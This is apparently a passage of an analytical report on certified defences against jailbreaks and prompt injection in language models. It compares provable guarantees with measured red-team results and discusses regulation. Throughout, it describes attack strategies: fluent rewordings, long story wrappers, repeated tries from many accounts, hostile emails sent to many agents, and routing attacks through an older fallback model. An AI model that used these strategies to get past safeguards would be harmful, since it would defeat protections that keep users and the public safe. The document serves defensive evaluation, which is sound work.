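| SmoothLLM | chance that a jailbreak survives a vote | suffixes like those already collected | random changes usually break the suffix | at least 95% of GCG-style attacks stopped, in a worked example | a fluent jailbreak |
| Sampling bounds | harmful-output probability | prompts or conversations from the tested distribution | independent draws, unchanged settings | at most 7.1% per conversation | a prompt found by search |
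| Conformal risk control | share of attacks that get through | examples like the calibration set | exchangeability | 1% limit for high-risk tool-call fields | a new type of jailbreak |
| PAC-Bayes | a judge's error rate | responses from the same source as the training examples | independent draws, unchanged model | at most 16.9% errors | a new style of attack |
| *Every prompt or document, but only particular outputs or actions* | | | | | |
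| VALID | probability of one exact answer | every prompt | a guide model finds that answer improbable | below 10⁻¹⁰ for 95% of forbidden test texts | a request for the same content in any wording |
| CaMeL | which actions an agent can take | any text in the documents it reads | the user's request is trustworthy | no action outside the plan | a false summary sent by a permitted email |

SmoothLLM is in the second group because an operator can only estimate how fragile suffixes are from a collection of them. The MTCR figure comes from random edits, so it is weaker than its position suggests.

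No guarantee in the table limits the total probability of harm from a complete system over every prompt. Consensus sampling comes closest, but its bound is useful only if enough of the models it compares are safe on the given prompt.

### What different attackers can do

The certificates for erase-and-check, smoothing and MTCR don't cover an attacker who freely rewords a request. The averages in the second group still apply if the tester's distribution contained similar rewordings in similar proportions, but that is unlikely when the attacker is looking for unusual ones. VALID's limit on each sentence holds however the attacker words the request. CaMeL assumes an honest user, so it isn't designed to stop this attacker.

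Long prompts can also fall outside a guarantee. A jailbreak that surrounds a request with 2,000 tokens of story adds 100 times as many tokens as erase-and-check covers at d = 20. The masking bound doesn't grow with the length of the message if the noise keeps a fixed share of it. RobustRAG, CaMeL and VALID have no limit on length. A sampling bound or a conformal threshold would cover such a jailbreak only if the operator included prompts of that length in the test data.

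Having many accounts helps an attacker against some certificates and not others. If a deterministic filter flags a request, erase-and-check flags it on every attempt, with any suffix of up to d tokens, so a thousand accounts are no more useful than one. A smoothed filter draws new noise each time, so a persistent attacker gets new chances. VALID's limits add up across requests. If the limit is 10⁻¹⁰ per response, the probability that a million requests produce a particular forbidden sentence is at most 10⁻⁴. CaMeL's guarantee has no failure probability to accumulate. Guarantees about averages protect least, because once one account finds a prompt that works, all the others can send it.

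Worst-case certificates have their clearest advantage against attackers who know the defence, because they already assume that knowledge. Chen and colleagues measured how much it can matter outside such certificates by attacking Llama-3-8B behind a filter that blocks improbable-looking text. Their search succeeded on 88% of requests when it took the whole defended system into account, but on only 8% when it targeted the model alone. A tester who ran only the second attack would have concluded that the filter worked well. With a larger search budget, the full attack reached 99.3%.

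Hostile documents require another kind of protection. A filter certified to recognise requests for bombs or malware can't be expected to flag "forward last month's messages to this address", which is harmless when the user writes it. Anthropic points out that an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes and reach every agent that summarises them, without having to choose a victim. RobustRAG's guarantee applies when the documents are used to answer a factual question and only a few are hostile. CaMeL's applies to the actions an agent takes after reading the documents. VALID's guarantee also applies when documents are hostile, because they are part of the prompt, which its guide never reads.

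The token-based certificates don't cover images, except for the hybrid version of smoothing, which allows small changes to both text and pixels. VALID's proof doesn't depend on the form of the prompt, so it should also hold for images, though Emde and colleagues tested only text. When an agent has tools, the main danger is its actions, which a limit on what it writes may not cover. CaMeL addresses this danger directly, but it offers less protection when the agent works by clicking on a screen, because the same permitted click can have different effects.

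### Why broken defences are an argument for proofs

Nasr and colleagues found that defences with near-zero attack success on fixed or weak tests mostly failed against attackers who adapted to them. This is a good reason to want worst-case proofs, which also cover attacks nobody has found yet. Nasr and colleagues compare this with cryptography, which defines security against all attackers with a stated amount of computing power. They add that a defence isn't secure in that sense if a cluster of GPUs can break it in a day.

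The existing proofs may not cover the attacks that broke those defences. Nasr and colleagues didn't test any of the certificates in the table, and the successful attacks shown in their paper are fluent paragraphs rather than small edits to a fixed request. More than 500 people also took part in a competition to find attacks by hand, and an edit radius of two tokens covers very little of what such people try.

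Defenders face a similar gap, because a certificate for a safety filter may rest on no doubtful assumption and still cover the wrong property. If a paraphrase gets past the filter, the user receives the harmful answer even though the theorem is true. In cryptography, by contrast, the proof usually covers the property the user wants, such as keeping a message secret, and the doubtful part is an assumption about how hard a mathematical problem is.

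### Four tests for an empty guarantee

A certificate can be correct and still tell an operator almost nothing. Four checks catch most such cases, and none requires following the proof.

Ordinary rewording can exceed the certified radius. Putting "Could you please" in front of a request adds about three tokens and shifts all the others, so a certificate for two token replacements no longer applies. An attacker can leave the certified set just as easily. The certificate may still stop one automated search method, but it shouldn't count as protection against jailbreaks in general.

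A certified limit is also of little use if the system would meet it without the defence. The eight models that Maple and colleagues attacked gave unsafe responses 18.65% of the time on average, so a certified limit of 20% on those prompts would have added little. The defended and undefended systems have to be compared under the same attack. RobustRAG's certified accuracy of 34% on short questions is low, but an ordinary system scored only 1% under attack.

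If a guarantee is supposed to cover unknown attacks but depends on a number the operator estimated from known ones, the reasoning is circular. SmoothLLM's ε has this problem, and so does any limit on how far attackers will shift the distribution of prompts. Erase-and-check also has a condition that attackers can violate, but anyone who has an attack and the request behind it can count the added tokens and see whether the theorem applies.

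The last check concerns the confidence level. Suppose a certificate limits harm to ε = one in a million with 95% confidence. The data behind it were unrepresentative with probability up to δ = 5%, and then the harm rate could be anything. Taking both possibilities together,

P(harm) ≤ ε + δ = 5.0001%

An operator who can tolerate only a one-in-a-million risk can't rely on a bound that has a one-in-twenty chance of being false. Unlike the other faults, this one is fairly easy to fix. A test with no failures needs about ln(1/δ)/ε responses, so lowering δ from 5% to one in a million takes only 4.6 times as many. The small ε is the main reason the test needs so many responses.

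### What developers and regulators use instead

In their published safety documents, the leading developers support claims about robustness with measurements and seem not to use certified bounds. The claims tend to be comparisons with earlier models, so they could be true of a model that fails often. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as "significantly more robust" to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, based on offline tests and jailbreak testing inside and outside the company. Anthropic calls Claude Fable 5.1 its "most robust Fable-class model to date" against prompt injection. Google DeepMind's *Advancing Gemini's security safeguards* (2025) calls Gemini 2.5 the company's "most secure model family to date".

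OpenAI reports that in its tests of jailbreaks for cyberattacks, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) has separate sections for fixed jailbreaks, multi-turn jailbreaks and prompt injections.

Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1, from September 2026, gives prompt-injection results by environment, by number of attempts, and with and without extra safeguards. It cites Nasr and colleagues in warning that fixed collections of attacks can give a false sense of security. In the card's own example, the security company Gray Swan trained an automated attacker on 40 coding scenarios and gave it 200 attempts at each. The attacker succeeded in 2.68% of attempts against Claude Opus 5 and 9.26% against Fable 5.1. Gray Swan then trained a stronger attacker for the same scenarios, and the rates rose to 90.93% for Opus 5 and 56.87% for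 Fable 5.1, reversing which model looked safer.

Even with Anthropic's extra detectors switched on, the attacker broke 36 of the 40 scenarios for Fable 5.1. Anthropic regards this test as much harsher than real conditions because the attacker could practise on the exact scenarios used for scoring. That is a fair point about how likely such an attack is, but a worst-case guarantee would have to hold against this attacker too.

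The same test shows how a certificate for one model could miss failures in the product around it. When a classifier suspects that a request to Fable 5.1 involves cyberattacks, the system passes it to an older model, Opus 4.8. All of the stronger attacker's successes came through Opus 4.8. Fable 5.1 itself answered 2,826 requests, and none of those attacks worked. Even a perfect proof about Fable 5.1 alone would therefore not have prevented any of the successful attacks.

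Some of Anthropic's results look almost like certificates. In one test, no attack on Fable 5.1 with its strongest safeguards on worked in any of 110 browser environments, with ten attempts in each. If the environments were a random sample, then by the Clopper–Pearson formula, at most 2.7% of similar ones would be vulnerable to those attacks, with 95% confidence. However, Anthropic selected the environments rather than sampling them randomly, and it developed the attacks against an older model.

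In tests where the model operates a computer through its screen, 2 of 2,800 attack attempts succeeded (0.07%). But these attempts covered 14 scenarios, and the attacker broke two of them. Even if those 14 were a random sample, up to about 39% of scenarios could be breakable within 200 attempts.

Measured rates also go out of date as attackers improve. The Decoder reported an attack success rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts against Opus 5 on Gray Swan's public benchmark. Anthropic's later card gives 4.8% for the same model, using a version of the benchmark with hundreds of new attacks, and different classifiers. A certificate stays valid as attacks improve, provided its assumptions still hold.

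Developers combine several imperfect components instead of proving a limit for one. OpenAI trains its model to refuse, adds classifiers around it, and looks for misuse afterwards, including across conversations. It is also more cautious with accounts it considers high-risk. Anthropic also restricts access. According to its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two products are the same model, but everyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, while organisations must apply for Mythos.

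These measures address repeated attempts and many accounts, which most certificates ignore, but nobody knows how often the layers fail together. Anthropic writes that an attack would have to defeat both its injection detector and its check on tool calls. If each missed 5% of attacks, 0.25% would get past both if the misses were independent, and 5% would if both missed the same attacks.

Company safety frameworks focus instead on whether a model is capable enough to need strong safeguards. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines capability levels at which a model could pose severe risk without further protection, and sets out how to detect those levels and prepare mitigations. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) also covers dangerous capabilities, threat modelling and safeguards.

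Regulators don't ask for certified bounds either. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to conduct and document adversarial testing. The accompanying July 2025 code of practice calls for safeguards that are robust enough under adversarial pressure such as jailbreaking, but it sets no maximum probability of failure and doesn't require a proof. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks but lets them choose the methods.

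If a regulator demanded a proved bound today, a developer could comply with a certificate for two-token edits or for an average over easy prompts. A useful rule would have to specify which inputs the bound must cover, and nobody knows how to prove a bound over the inputs that matter for jailbreaks in general.

### Whether partial certificates help or mislead

The best argument for partial certificates is that they permanently rule out some attacks. If an agent can't send money to an account that a document supplied, its operator doesn't need to predict how the next malicious document will be worded. The Decoder reports that OpenAI has conceded prompt injection may never be fully solved. If so, limiting what a successful injection can do is more promising than trying to recognise every one. CaMeL's strong results in the AutoDojo tests support this.

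Certificates are also easier to check than test results. The error in the reported radius of 14.6 tokens was found by doing arithmetic on the printed theorem, without rerunning the experiment. A measured success rate can't be checked this way. Outsiders can't tell from a rate of 0.07% whether the attacker was strong, and Gray Swan's two attackers show how much the rate depends on the attacker's strength.

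An argument against certified guarantees is that people outside the field could easily take "certified" to mean that the whole product is safe. Someone who reads that a filter is certified against adversarial prompts is unlikely to ask whether the guarantee covers only two replaced tokens. They may then rely on the certificate instead of testing that would have found the real weaknesses.

A certified defence can also make attacks its certificate doesn't cover more successful, as smoothing did when Vicuna was tested with a jailbreak made of worked examples. The protection must also justify the defence's drawbacks, which for erase-and-check can include a large loss of accuracy on ordinary instructions.

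A certificate's value against real attacks depends on what it limits. An unauthorised payment is itself the harm, so a proof that an agent can't make one is valuable even if the agent can still be tricked into writing nonsense. A filter's label is only a proxy for harm, so a proof about the label doesn't help when an attacker finds a harmful request the filter doesn't recognise. An operator should deploy a defence with this second kind of certificate only if tests show that the defended system does no worse than the undefended one against attacks the proof doesn't cover.
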